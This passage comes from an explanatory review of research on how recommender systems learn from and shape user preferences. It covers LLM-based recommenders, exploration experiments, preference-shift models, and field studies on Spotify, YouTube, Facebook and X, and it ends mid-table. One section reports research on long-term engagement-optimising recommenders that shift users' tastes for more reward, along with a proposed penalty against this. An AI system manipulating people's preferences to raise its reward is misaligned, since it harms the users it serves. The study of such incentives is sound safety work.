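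### Recommenders built on language models

A language model could fill some of the gaps in a log, because it has learned about films, books and people from text. Some recommenders already use one to describe a user's tastes, or to predict which of two items with no recorded reactions the user would prefer, and then train on the output. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested what happens when such predictions enter the feedback loop.

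The study tested three systems using data on films, books and local businesses. In the first, GPT-4o wrote profiles of users and items. In the second, GPT-4o generated artificial user reactions as extra training data. In the third, a smaller model, OPT-6.7B, made the recommendations itself. In each of the simulation's five periods, users received as many recommendations as they had actually consumed items, the simulation recorded all of these recommendations as consumed, and the system was retrained.

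In its profiles of users in the film data, GPT-4o guessed the wrong occupation for 93% and the wrong gender for 25%. It described many people as film critics, an occupation that doesn't appear in the dataset. Between 4% and 13% of OPT-6.7B's recommendations were for items that weren't in the catalogue. These errors persisted through all five periods, and the recommendations generally shifted further towards popular items.

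Park and colleagues also examined which item in a user's history received the most attention from OPT-6.7B when it made a recommendation. For 86% to 92% of users, the system itself had recommended that item earlier. The researchers suggest that the system may be reinforcing its own output.

However, recording every recommendation as consumed means that users can never reject anything. In the genre example, this would be like recording a click on every video of genre A. Park and colleagues call this setting a stress test, and they also ran a version in which half of the new items came from users' real behaviour. The share of users for whom a past recommendation received the most attention then fell to between 45% and 65%. Since about half of the new items were recommendations, this is roughly what we'd expect if the model focused on recent items regardless of their source.

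Real behaviour also improved the recommendations. When all new data came from recommendations, the share of relevant items that OPT-6.7B found on the film data fell by up to 6% over the five periods, but it rose by 24% when half of the new data was real behaviour. OPT-6.7B dates from 2022 and is far weaker than current models, so its rate of invented items is a poor guide to a new system's rate. But profiles by two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B, contained similar kinds of errors.

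### What exploration achieves on real platforms

Ordinary experiments can miss the benefits of exploration. If a platform explores with one group of users and discovers a good video, it can recommend that video to the comparison group too. Both groups' recommenders also usually train on the same data.

Su, Wang and colleagues at Google avoided the first problem in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) by dividing the videos as well as the users. On a large short-video platform, they gave each group 5% of the users and its own 5% of the videos. One group's recommender reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received enough positive reactions, it had to compete for the other slots.

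In the group with reserved slots, more than twice as many videos received over 100 further positive reactions within a week. About 50% more passed each of three much higher thresholds within three months, the highest being 10 million. So the usual recommender had been missing videos that could become very popular, as well as some with a small audience.

This doesn't show that users were happier. To test that, Su and colleagues kept some users from seeing a random share of all videos for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further when they hid more videos. They infer that finding more good videos would raise that number. This is plausible, but hiding random videos isn't the exact reverse of promoting obscure ones.

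In another experiment, they trained one model on data from users who had received exploratory recommendations and another on data from users who hadn't. They then used both models without exploration, so that only the training data differed. The model trained on exploratory data made less uncertain predictions, and its users were more satisfied. The difference in satisfaction kept growing over three months.

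They also tested a recommender that explores by estimating how uncertain each prediction is and drawing a score at random from the plausible range. An item with little data has a wide range, so it sometimes scores high enough to be recommended, which lets the system learn whether users like it. Over six weeks, users of this version reacted positively to 1.25% more topics than users of the normal one.

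*PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues at Meta, 2023) measured the loss from showing users exploratory videos separately from the benefit of training on the resulting data. Its four-week experiment on Facebook Watch, a video service, had four groups of users. Two groups received exploratory videos, from creators the user hadn't interacted with before, in about 6% of their slots. One of these groups, and one of the two that received no exploratory videos, had a model trained on data from exploration. All the training sets were the same size. The table compares three of the groups with the one that had neither exploratory videos nor a model trained on exploration data.

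| Exploratory videos shown | Model trained on exploratory data | Engagement | Strong connections to creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change | +3.50% |

Exploration made people's feeds slightly less engaging, but the data it produced slightly improved the model, even for people who saw no exploratory videos. A platform could therefore explore with some users and improve recommendations for others.

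The last column counts how often users engaged repeatedly with the same creator. Some of the increase may come from the method itself, which kept offering users videos from new creators whose earlier videos they had liked.

The 0.28% gain suggests that Facebook's model was missing something about its users, but not much. Four weeks may be too short to measure the full benefit, since the gain in Google's experiment was still growing after three months. The engagement figure is also an average, so it could hide larger gains for a few people with unusual tastes.

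A platform can also explore by accident. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a 2022 campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users, in which celebrities recorded videos telling people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave these videos a higher score for a random group of users until each had received one.

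People in this group used the app 14.75% more at night during the campaign than people in the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, their night-time use was still 3.6% higher. Luo and colleagues think the campaign worked as forced exploration, because the recommender learned from people's reactions about an interest in celebrities and related entertainment that it had missed, and changed their feeds accordingly.

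The experiment provides good evidence that the campaign increased use, but why it did is less certain because the researchers couldn't observe what the model learned. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only 0.6%, while gaming videos' share rose by 3.9%, perhaps because people who stay up later watch more gaming videos. The researchers also predicted that feeds would change most for people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Nor can the researchers rule out that the videos worked as advertising for the platform.

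The effect is also surprisingly large for a video reminder that usually lasted less than 30 seconds. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole increase, they nearly doubled night-time use among the additional 16% who received one.

If the recommender did learn something, it used that knowledge to keep people watching at an hour when the campaign was meant to get them to sleep. Filling a gap in a model's data can make its predictions more accurate without making its users better off.

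## How does a preference people bring differ from one the recommender produces?

Luo and colleagues think the bedtime campaign worked because the recommender detected an interest in celebrities that people already had. But the videos could also have created that interest, and the rise in night-time use fits both explanations.

### Loyalty, prior taste and induced preference

Suppose a woman plays jazz on the same music service every evening. Platform loyalty may explain why she uses that service and not a rival, but it doesn't explain why she plays jazz. The table compares three explanations for that. A neutral menu is the same for every user, whatever they played before.

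| Why she plays jazz | Would she choose it from a neutral menu now? | Would she choose it if she had never used the service? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior taste | Yes | Yes |
| Induced preference | Yes | No |
| The service offers her little else | No | No |

The service can answer the first question by showing her a neutral menu. The second depends on what would have happened if her life had gone differently, so researchers can only estimate the answer by comparing her with similar people.

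In the models of competing platforms, loyalty is called "inherent preference", where "inherent" means only that its value is set outside the model. Real loyalty may come from habits the platform created rather than from a person's character. After eight years, the woman has hundreds of playlists on the service and knows where everything is, and each evening she spends there gives her another reason to come back. If loyalty grows with use, a platform that wins users early may keep receiving their data long after a better rival appears.

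Calling a taste "prior" means only that this recommender didn't produce it. The woman may have picked up her taste for jazz from her parents, the radio or another company's recommender.

### Why a log may not tell them apart

A *Pólya urn* is a simple model of choices that reinforce themselves. For example, each user might have an urn with one jazz ball and one rock ball. To choose a song, the user draws a ball at random and plays that genre, then puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. Every jazz song makes the next choice more likely to be jazz.

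In a second hypothetical group, users' tastes never change. Each user chooses jazz with a fixed probability p, and the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows how likely each group is to produce some short sequences.

| Songs played | Urn users | Users with fixed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz, jazz | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | Average of p² = 1/3 |
| Jazz, rock | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | Average of p(1 − p) = 1/6 |
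| Jazz, jazz, jazz | 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 | Average of p³ = 1/4 |
| Jazz, rock, jazz | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 | Average of p²(1 − p) = 1/12 |

Any given sequence of j jazz songs and r rock songs has the same probability in both groups, j! × r! / (j + r + 1)!. So no one could tell from a log of these choices which group produced it, however many users it covered.

The two groups match for different reasons. The first song changes an urn user. It doesn't change users with fixed tastes, but those who play jazz first are more likely to be jazz fans, and their average p is 2/3.

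Assigning people's first song at random distinguishes a preference they bring from one the recommender produces. An urn user's next choice is jazz with probability 2/3 if they were assigned jazz and 1/3 if they were assigned rock. For users with fixed tastes, the probability is 1/2 either way, because the assigned song is unrelated to their tastes. The urn probabilities assume that an assigned song affects people as much as one they chose.

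Real effects may be much smaller. If each song added only a tenth of a ball, the two probabilities would be about 52% and 48%. An experiment would then need about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The recommender could also be what behaves like the urn. Suppose the service offers jazz in proportion to how much jazz someone has played, and the person plays whatever comes up. The log has the same probabilities again, although nobody's taste has changed. Researchers can't tell this apart from a change in taste just by assigning songs at random, because the assigned song also enters the log and alters the next offer. They must also give everyone the same menu afterwards, or measure their tastes away from the service.

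### State dependence and heterogeneity

Economists have studied the same problem for decades. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) asked why people who have experienced something, such as unemployment, are more likely to experience it again. One explanation, which Heckman calls *true state dependence*, is that the experience changes their later choices or opportunities. The other, *heterogeneity*, is that people differed from the start in ways the data don't record. Past experience can then look like a cause of later experience when it only reflects those differences.

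The difference matters for policy because a change to a recommender can have lasting effects on people's tastes only if recommendations shape those tastes. Similarly, a temporary jobs programme can have lasting benefits if unemployment damages people's later prospects, but not if some people are simply more prone to unemployment.

Heckman applied the distinction to the employment of married American women from 1968 to 1974. Among 198 women aged 45 to 59, past work made current work more likely even after allowing for unrecorded differences between them. Among 332 women aged 30 to 44, the effect seemed weak. Estimates that accounted poorly for these differences greatly overstated the effect of past work. A study that attributes all of users' repeated choices to the recommender could make the same mistake.

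Logs can sometimes distinguish fixed tastes from tastes that listening changes. Heckman notes that the exact match requires both kinds of ball to have the same effect, as well as a particular spread of fixed tastes. Suppose jazz songs add a ball and rock songs don't. Jazz followed by rock then has probability 1/6, while rock followed by jazz has probability 1/4. With fixed tastes, the two orders are always equally likely, so a long enough log would reveal the difference. But if jazz became more fashionable during the study, rock followed by jazz would also become more common. The order of songs is therefore useful evidence only if researchers can rule out other reasons for change.

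State dependence is also broader than induced preference. Someone who watches the first episode of a series is more likely to watch the second, but their taste in television may not have changed. And people can change their own tastes through choices that no recommender suggested.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) used data on two million American Netflix users to separate "inherent" demand for a title from demand created by recommending it. They compared users who received a recommendation for a title with an average user who didn't. About 51% of the difference in viewing came from the first group already being more interested in the title. Another 42% came from aiming recommendations at people who respond strongly to them, and 7% from the boost a recommendation would give with any user.

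"Inherent" here means demand that doesn't depend on the current recommendation, which differs from its meaning in the competition models. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate each person's tastes from their viewing history, which includes things that Netflix recommended earlier, so some of the 51% could reflect tastes that Netflix helped to create. They cite Heckman's problem, but say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating the two explanations.

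### Models in which interests run to extremes

If recommendations do change tastes, mathematical models can show where this might lead. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in an item, or a category of items, as a number with no upper or lower limit. Each time the system shows the item, the user's interest moves up or down. They prove two results about an item that the system goes on showing forever:

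- **Weak degeneracy.** Suppose that above some level interest always has a chance of rising, and below it always has a chance of falling. Under a technical continuity condition, interest will then, with probability 1, stray beyond any limit at some point, though it may come back.
- **Strong degeneracy.** Suppose also that each step has a maximum size and that, far from the middle, interest moves further outwards on average by at least some fixed amount. It will then go to plus or minus infinity for good.

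Weak degeneracy is a mild conclusion that follows from mild conditions. Someone whose interest in jazz varies from day to day along a bell curve, and always tends back to normal, would meet the definition, because an extreme day will come given endless time. Strong degeneracy is much closer to what critics of recommenders fear, but it requires extreme interests to keep reinforcing themselves.

A simpler version of the model shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose someone's interest in an item starts at 0.1 and grows by 5% each time they see it. After 50 viewings, their interest is about 1.15, and it keeps growing with each further viewing. If they get bored instead and their interest shrinks by 5% each time, it falls to about 0.008 after 50 viewings.

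Jiang and colleagues then simulated a self-reinforcing user with 100 items, shown five at a time. All the recommenders they tested eventually drove the user's interests to extremes. The quickest was the one that had data on which interests would grow fastest, followed by one that had the user's exact current interests, and then two standard methods that learn by exploring. A recommender that chose at random was by far the slowest.

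When the researchers added a little randomness, or exploration, to the recommender that had access to the user's interests, those interests became extreme faster. Suppose a user slightly prefers jazz to rock, but each rock song they enjoy raises their interest in rock ten times as much as a jazz song raises their interest in jazz. A recommender that always picks the current favourite will keep playing jazz. If it sometimes tries rock, the user's interest in rock will soon overtake their interest in jazz, and the recommender will then play rock constantly. Larger amounts of randomness slowed the move to extremes, because the recommender no longer showed any item often enough.

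Exploration can correct a model's errors about its users while also speeding up changes in those users. Jiang and colleagues found that the best protection against these changes was to combine continual exploration with a growing catalogue, so that no item appears too often. But their model treats items as independent. If hearing one jazz record raises interest in all jazz, a steady supply of new jazz records wouldn't help.

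### Preference amplification

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) criticised this independence assumption. In their model, the recommender represents each item by a list of features and each user by a list of weights on those features. It multiplies each feature by the user's weight for it and adds the results to get a score, which it uses to predict the probability that the user will like the item. The recommender is more likely to show items with higher scores.

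The central assumption is that users *drift*, meaning that they like an item with a positive score more than the recommender predicts, and an item with a negative score less. With a score of 0.7 and the middle setting for how easily users drift, the recommender predicts a 67% chance that the user will like the item, but the real chance is 83%. The recommender learns from this and raises the score, and the user drifts again. The gap is about half a percentage point at a score of 2, but it never disappears.

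Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has only one resting point, where the recommender's weights for the user are all zero and it predicts that the user is indifferent to everything. From any other starting point, the overall size of the weights grows in every round if the items' features vary enough. The proof doesn't establish how quickly the weights grow.

The result depends largely on this assumption, which guarantees that the user's preference is always stronger than the recommender estimates. A recommender that started with cautious estimates would also raise its scores for a while as it learned about a strong, fixed taste. Those scores would eventually stop rising, but a short log might look the same whether the taste was fixed or changing.

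In simulations, a user who leaned towards a rare kind of content received more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. The rare content was meant to represent material such as borderline nudity. Ordinary items that resembled it acted as a "bridge" to it.

*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary for general readers, covers two separate problems. A system may give too much weight to clicks that don't reflect what the user wants, or the user's preferences may drift towards harmful items. Facebook tested showing less borderline content to users who saw a lot of it, and their overall engagement rose by up to 2%. The test didn't measure users' preferences, so we can't tell from it which problem Facebook had.

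### Satisfying people by changing them

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent both tastes and items as arrows of length 1. A user's liking for an item is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each recommendation, the user's arrow turns towards an item they like and away from one they dislike:

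new taste = old taste + η × (liking for the item) × item, rescaled to length 1

Here η (eta) measures how impressionable the user is. Suppose η is 0.1, and a service recommends only jazz to someone who somewhat likes jazz but prefers rock.

| Jazz recommendations so far | Liking for jazz | Liking for rock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

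The rock fan has become a jazz fan. The service would have done slightly better by recommending rock, but however long the user stays, the total enjoyment lost by choosing jazz is less than that of four perfect recommendations. Dean and Morgenstern prove more generally that little enjoyment is lost if a recommender finds something the user mildly likes and keeps showing it. If user satisfaction is the only goal, learning what people originally wanted adds little.

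The model exaggerates how much listeners lose their taste for rock. Because every arrow has length 1, a listener in the model can like jazz more only by liking rock less, though a real listener might come to love both.

In earlier work with the same model, showing everyone the same content split the population into two opposed camps. With personal recommendations, each user instead moves towards the item recommended to them. If there are fewer items than users, people who began with slightly different tastes end up with the same taste, which Dean and Morgenstern call *mode collapse*.

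They also ask how a recommender could avoid changing people's tastes. A random mixture of items can do better than always showing the closest available item, which fails because the user gradually moves towards it. If someone's taste lies midway between two fairly similar kinds of film, showing each half the time lets the two pulls cancel out. The proof requires a varied enough catalogue and users who become less impressionable over time.

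The recommender also needs to know the user's initial taste. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the user's reactions can distinguish this taste from similar ones if the recommendations cover every dimension of taste. But this result assumes we already know how recommendations change people, and the urn example shows that we may not be able to tell from a log whether they change people at all.

Users in these three models cannot resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their "innate preferences". If real users do this, a model of passive users will overestimate how far their tastes move.

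### Estimating and penalising shifts

In all these models, the change in taste is a side effect. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) raises the concern that recommenders can have an incentive to cause it. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward over time, and a company can use it to increase long-term engagement. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, such a system can get more reward by moving people towards them, even if nobody intended it to.

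The paper proposes estimating these shifts before releasing a new recommender. A model learns from logs of what the old system offered and what people chose. It infers each person's changing preferences from those choices, then predicts how the preferences would change under the new system. The method has to assume a rule that connects preferences to choices.

Designers of recommenders need to decide which preference shifts are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues ask how much a person would have valued the recommended items if their preferences had developed differently. They use two baselines, the person's initial preferences and the preferences the person would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. Their penalised system is designed to score well on both baselines and on the person's current preferences.

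The table shows total scores in a simulation. A short-term recommender tries to maximise engagement at each step, while a long-term one tries to maximise the total.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

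The long-term recommender produced the most engagement by shifting people's tastes toward content they would originally have got nothing from. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company might not accept it.

This shows that the method can work, but not that real recommenders manipulate people. All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation to reward recommenders for changing users' preferences. Estimating preferences from logs also made the unpenalised long-term recommender look safer than it was. Judged by users' initial preferences, its estimated score was 1.28, but its true score was −0.08. The estimates still ranked the penalised system above it.

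### Compared with what?

Estimates of a recommender's influence can depend on the baseline. Suppose a listener chose jazz 40% of the time when they joined a service and chooses it 70% of the time a year later, but would have reached 60% with random recommendations. The recommender's influence is 30 percentage points when measured from the listener's starting rate, but 10 when measured from the rate under random recommendations.

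Both baselines have problems. Comparing people with their initial preferences makes every change look suspect, including those that would have happened anyway, and Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep people the same. Random recommendations aren't neutral either, because they reflect the catalogue. If 90% of the songs are pop, a random feed will be mostly pop. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, even random recommendations eventually pushed interests to extremes. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare each person with a version of that person who could take in all the available content and decide freely how to change, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

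*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how fast a system changes people's preferences, as well as how much. The system would have a maximum shift for each step and a total "influence budget" for a longer period. It would still need a baseline, and the paper says the right one depends on a person's culture and stage of life. If researchers can't observe preferences directly, the paper suggests comparing what people choose in a fixed setting. This resembles the neutral menu, and it would prevent a change in what the system offers from being mistaken for a change in taste.

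### When is an induced preference a bad one?

*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, models how people learn their own tastes from what they consume. Whether they learn the truth depends on how their experiences vary. Someone who has only heard jazz in noisy restaurants can't easily tell whether they dislike the music or the noise. The paper shows that people learn most when they experience one good at a time, and that other patterns of exposure can preserve or strengthen a mistaken belief.

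Discovery blurs the line between prior and induced preference. Someone who loves jazz the first time a recommender plays it already had the taste in one sense, although she would never have chosen jazz herself. Discovery and reinforcement still affect a group differently. If people are only discovering their tastes, some will find they dislike jazz, so hearing it needn't make it more popular on average.

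Other tastes really are new. Many people have to learn to enjoy olives, opera or difficult novels, and few of them regret it. A recommender that helped someone acquire such a taste would have induced a preference, but it would be odd to call that harm.

Whether people end up satisfied is a poor measure of these changes, because their preferences may have adjusted to what was available without their intending it. The philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences *adaptive* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He used the idea to criticise utilitarian theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since people with few options may learn to want little.

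The rock fan in Dean and Morgenstern's model is in a similar position. The service never plays rock, and her liking for it fades. Meanwhile, her satisfaction with what she hears rises from 0.50 to 0.97, so a company that measured only satisfaction would count this as a success. But her scores would be the same if she had decided to learn about jazz and asked a friend to choose the records. Elster distinguishes deliberately shaping one's own desires from adapting without noticing. The difference is in how the change came about, which satisfaction scores don't measure.

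Asking her doesn't settle the matter. Before the change, she might have objected to losing her love of rock, but children would object to many of the tastes they will have as adults. Afterwards she may be glad of the change, but so might someone whose tastes had been manipulated. The service could offer her rock again. If she returned to it, her preference for jazz probably depended on the lack of alternatives. If she didn't, she might have acquired a lasting taste, or only a strong habit.

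Adaptive preferences aren't always bad for people either. Someone whose injury stops them from running may be better off if they come to prefer swimming. But nobody chose that limit, whereas a company decides what its recommender offers and could recommend rock music again.

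## What do experiments show about recommenders changing what people want?

Researchers have run experiments in which they randomly assign recommendations to many people. Some record only what the system showed or what people chose. Others also measure what people want or believe afterwards, which is necessary to detect an induced preference.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Some services show a predicted rating next to each item, and that number can influence people. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on this effect. In the first two, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. Their ratings moved towards the system's predictions, an example of *anchoring*, in which people's judgements drift towards a number they have just seen. The effect was linear, so moving a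 prediction twice as far moved the ratings about twice as far.

Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars if she saw no prediction, and that her rating moves 30% of the way towards any prediction shown (an invented figure). A prediction of 4 stars raises her rating to 3.3, so the recommender appears to be wrong by 0.7 stars when it is really wrong by 1, and its observed loss is too low. But if the system learns from her rating and predicts 3.3 for a similar programme, she rates that one 3.09, and the error soon almost disappears if this continues. This assumes that her real taste stays at 3.

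The experiments can't confirm that assumption. A higher rating straight after a programme could mean that people enjoyed it more, or only that they had a number in mind when they answered. It doesn't show that they would choose similar programmes a month later. Feeds like Facebook's and X's rank posts without displaying a predicted rating, so this kind of anchoring is less relevant there.

### Podcasts on Spotify

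*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment on Spotify that measured what people chose. It studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, each user had a row of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. About half saw podcasts that a neural network had picked using their music listening and demographic details. The rest saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. The table shows how the first group differed from the second.

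| Where people started the podcast | Podcasts played per user | Variety of categories, among people who played any |
|---|---|---|
| Home screen | +55.75% | −17.70% |
| Rest of the app | +10.47% | −3.31% |
| Whole app | +28.90% | −11.51% |

Podcast plays rose from about 77 to 99 per 1,000 users. The whole increase came from more people trying podcasts, since those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

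The researchers measured variety with *Shannon entropy*, which is zero if all of a person's listening falls in one category and rises as they spread it more evenly. A fall of 11.5% is about the change from an even split between two categories to a 70:30 split. While each person's listening narrowed, listeners became less like one another, and a measure of the differences between them rose by 6%.

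These comparisons of variety include only people who played a podcast, and the personal suggestions led many people to play one who otherwise wouldn't have. Holtz and colleagues therefore made a separate estimate for people who would have listened either way. It relies on further statistical assumptions but shows a similar fall in variety, of about 11%.

Category tags also measure variety only roughly. The researchers divided each play equally among a podcast's tags, so one play of a podcast with four tags scores 1.39, while playing two podcasts with one tag each, from different categories, scores 0.69. Some of the fall could therefore be because the personal suggestions had fewer tags, which Holtz and colleagues couldn't rule out.

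The change in the rest of the app is the best hint that the suggestions changed what people wanted, because they appeared only on the home screen. Holtz and colleagues think it shows that recommendations might affect people's preferences. But people may simply have found a podcast on the home screen and later played the next episode from their library.

In a later version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues followed users for two and a half months after the experiment. The differences in plays and variety quickly shrank, and some disappeared. This happened on the home screen and elsewhere in the app, which suggests that most people hadn't acquired a lasting taste. However, the number of podcasts Spotify displayed on its home screen varied considerably in those months, which makes the result harder to interpret.

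The experiment also gave people's tastes little chance to change. The ten suggestions stayed the same throughout, and the row disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast. The system didn't adjust to people's reactions or offer them more of what they had just tried. In the bedtime campaign, by contrast, the recommender kept learning, and the rise in night-time use continued after the campaign ended.

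Other field experiments on consumption have had different results. Holtz and colleagues cite one on a news site, where personalisation also reduced the variety of what each person read, including in sections that weren't personalised. In another, a recommender left the variety of each person's consumption unchanged or slightly increased it, but made sales across the whole population more concentrated. Variety can increase for each person while decreasing across the group. For example, if four people who each consumed a different item, A, B, C or D, all switch to A and B, each person goes from one item to two, while the group goes from four items to two.

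### What YouTube offers and what viewers choose

The usual political fear is that a recommender leads people towards extreme material. To separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts that copied real people. They picked 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of a panel of Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Most of the histories came from people who watched far-right channels.

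For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the person's first 60 videos, which gave the recommender the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed the recommender instead. Of those three, one always played the top sidebar suggestion, another picked sidebar suggestions at random, and the third picked at random from the homepage.

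On average, the bots that followed the recommender watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. Another experiment with far-left viewers had similar results. In a separate test, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's history. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

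This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube draws passive viewers towards ever more extreme videos, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019. It is weaker evidence about where viewers' tastes come from. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the person and the bots the person's "preference". But real viewers follow recommendations too, so some of this preference could come from earlier recommendations, as with the Netflix estimates. The study measures what YouTube showed and what people chose, but it can't show whether recommendations change tastes, because the bots had no tastes that could change.

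Two other audits with bots found political slants in what platforms offer, but neither measured whether the slant persuaded anyone. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots in six political groups and reached the conclusion in its title. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that bots received a Republican-leaning mix of videos, and used models to check whether differences in views, likes and follower numbers could explain the skew.

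### Twenty-three minutes on an imitation YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, measured attitudes as well as choices. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 Americans. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later they watched an opening video on the issue, chose up to four more and answered the questions again. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

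Before each choice, participants saw four real YouTube recommendations. In the balanced menu, two of the four took the same side as the video the person had just watched, and in the slanted menu, three did. Compared with the balanced menu, the slanted menu led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often.

Attitudes barely changed, and most differences between the menus were indistinguishable from zero. The largest exception, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), was a shift of 0.05 in one experiment among moderates who had started with a conservative video. This is equivalent to one in five of them moving one step to the right on every five-point question. The opening video also had an effect with the slanted menu, leaving moderates who started with a conservative video slightly more conservative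 than those who started with a liberal one.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. People watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Moderates' views depended on which side the videos took, but sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than sequences that didn't.

These experiments are strong evidence against large, rapid effects, since the first three could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. However, the two menus led to fairly similar viewing. Someone who picks the one opposing video from a slanted menu is next offered three more from the opposing side, so a person who clicked at random would choose their own side about 62% of the time, compared with 50% on the balanced menu. Over four choices, that 12-point difference amounts to about half a video, and the liberals' 6-point difference to about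 a quarter of one. Such a small difference is unlikely to have changed many minds about gun control.

Liu and colleagues argue that 23 minutes is long for this kind of research, because the median exposure in comparable experiments was 101 seconds. They acknowledge that they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. In a longer experiment that they cite, another team nudged more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users towards balanced news. The users' news consumption became more balanced, but the researchers detected no change in attitudes.

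### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments on real political feeds took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and had agreed that it couldn't block the results.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how one-sided people's feeds were. The median American user received about 50% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 15% from those on the other side. About a fifth of users received more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

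The experiment included 23,377 users who had agreed to take part. For three months, Facebook ranked content from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a random group, which reduced that content's share of what they saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including how extreme people's views were, how they felt about the other party and whether they believed false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

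Cutting posts from like-minded sources by a third changed people's political reading less than it might seem. Only about 7% of the median user's feed was political, and a little over half of that came from like-minded sources. Removing a third of those like-minded political posts would take away roughly one in every 80 posts in the feed. Nyhan and colleagues deliberately included non-political posts in the cut, because even a friend's holiday photos can carry political cues. Most of the replacement posts came from sources that leaned neither way, not from opposing ones, and people became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

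Another of these experiments, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months. The sample was more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram, according to the journalist Mathew Ingram. People saw a different mix of content and spent less time on the platforms, but their polarisation didn't measurably change. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023) describes a further experiment that reduced the number of reshared posts, which also left political attitudes unchanged.

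Unlike the audits, these experiments measured what people believed afterwards. But each took something away from people who already used the platforms, so none measured the effect of introducing a feed algorithm.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off on X, because its users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, recruited active American users in the summer of 2023, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people in the main sample, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and a quarter the chronological one.

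The table compares people who switched feeds with those who started on the same feed and stayed there. The numbers are in standard deviations. For political opinions, positive numbers mean a more conservative or pro-Kremlin position.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Priority given to conservative policy issues | +0.11 | +0.04 |
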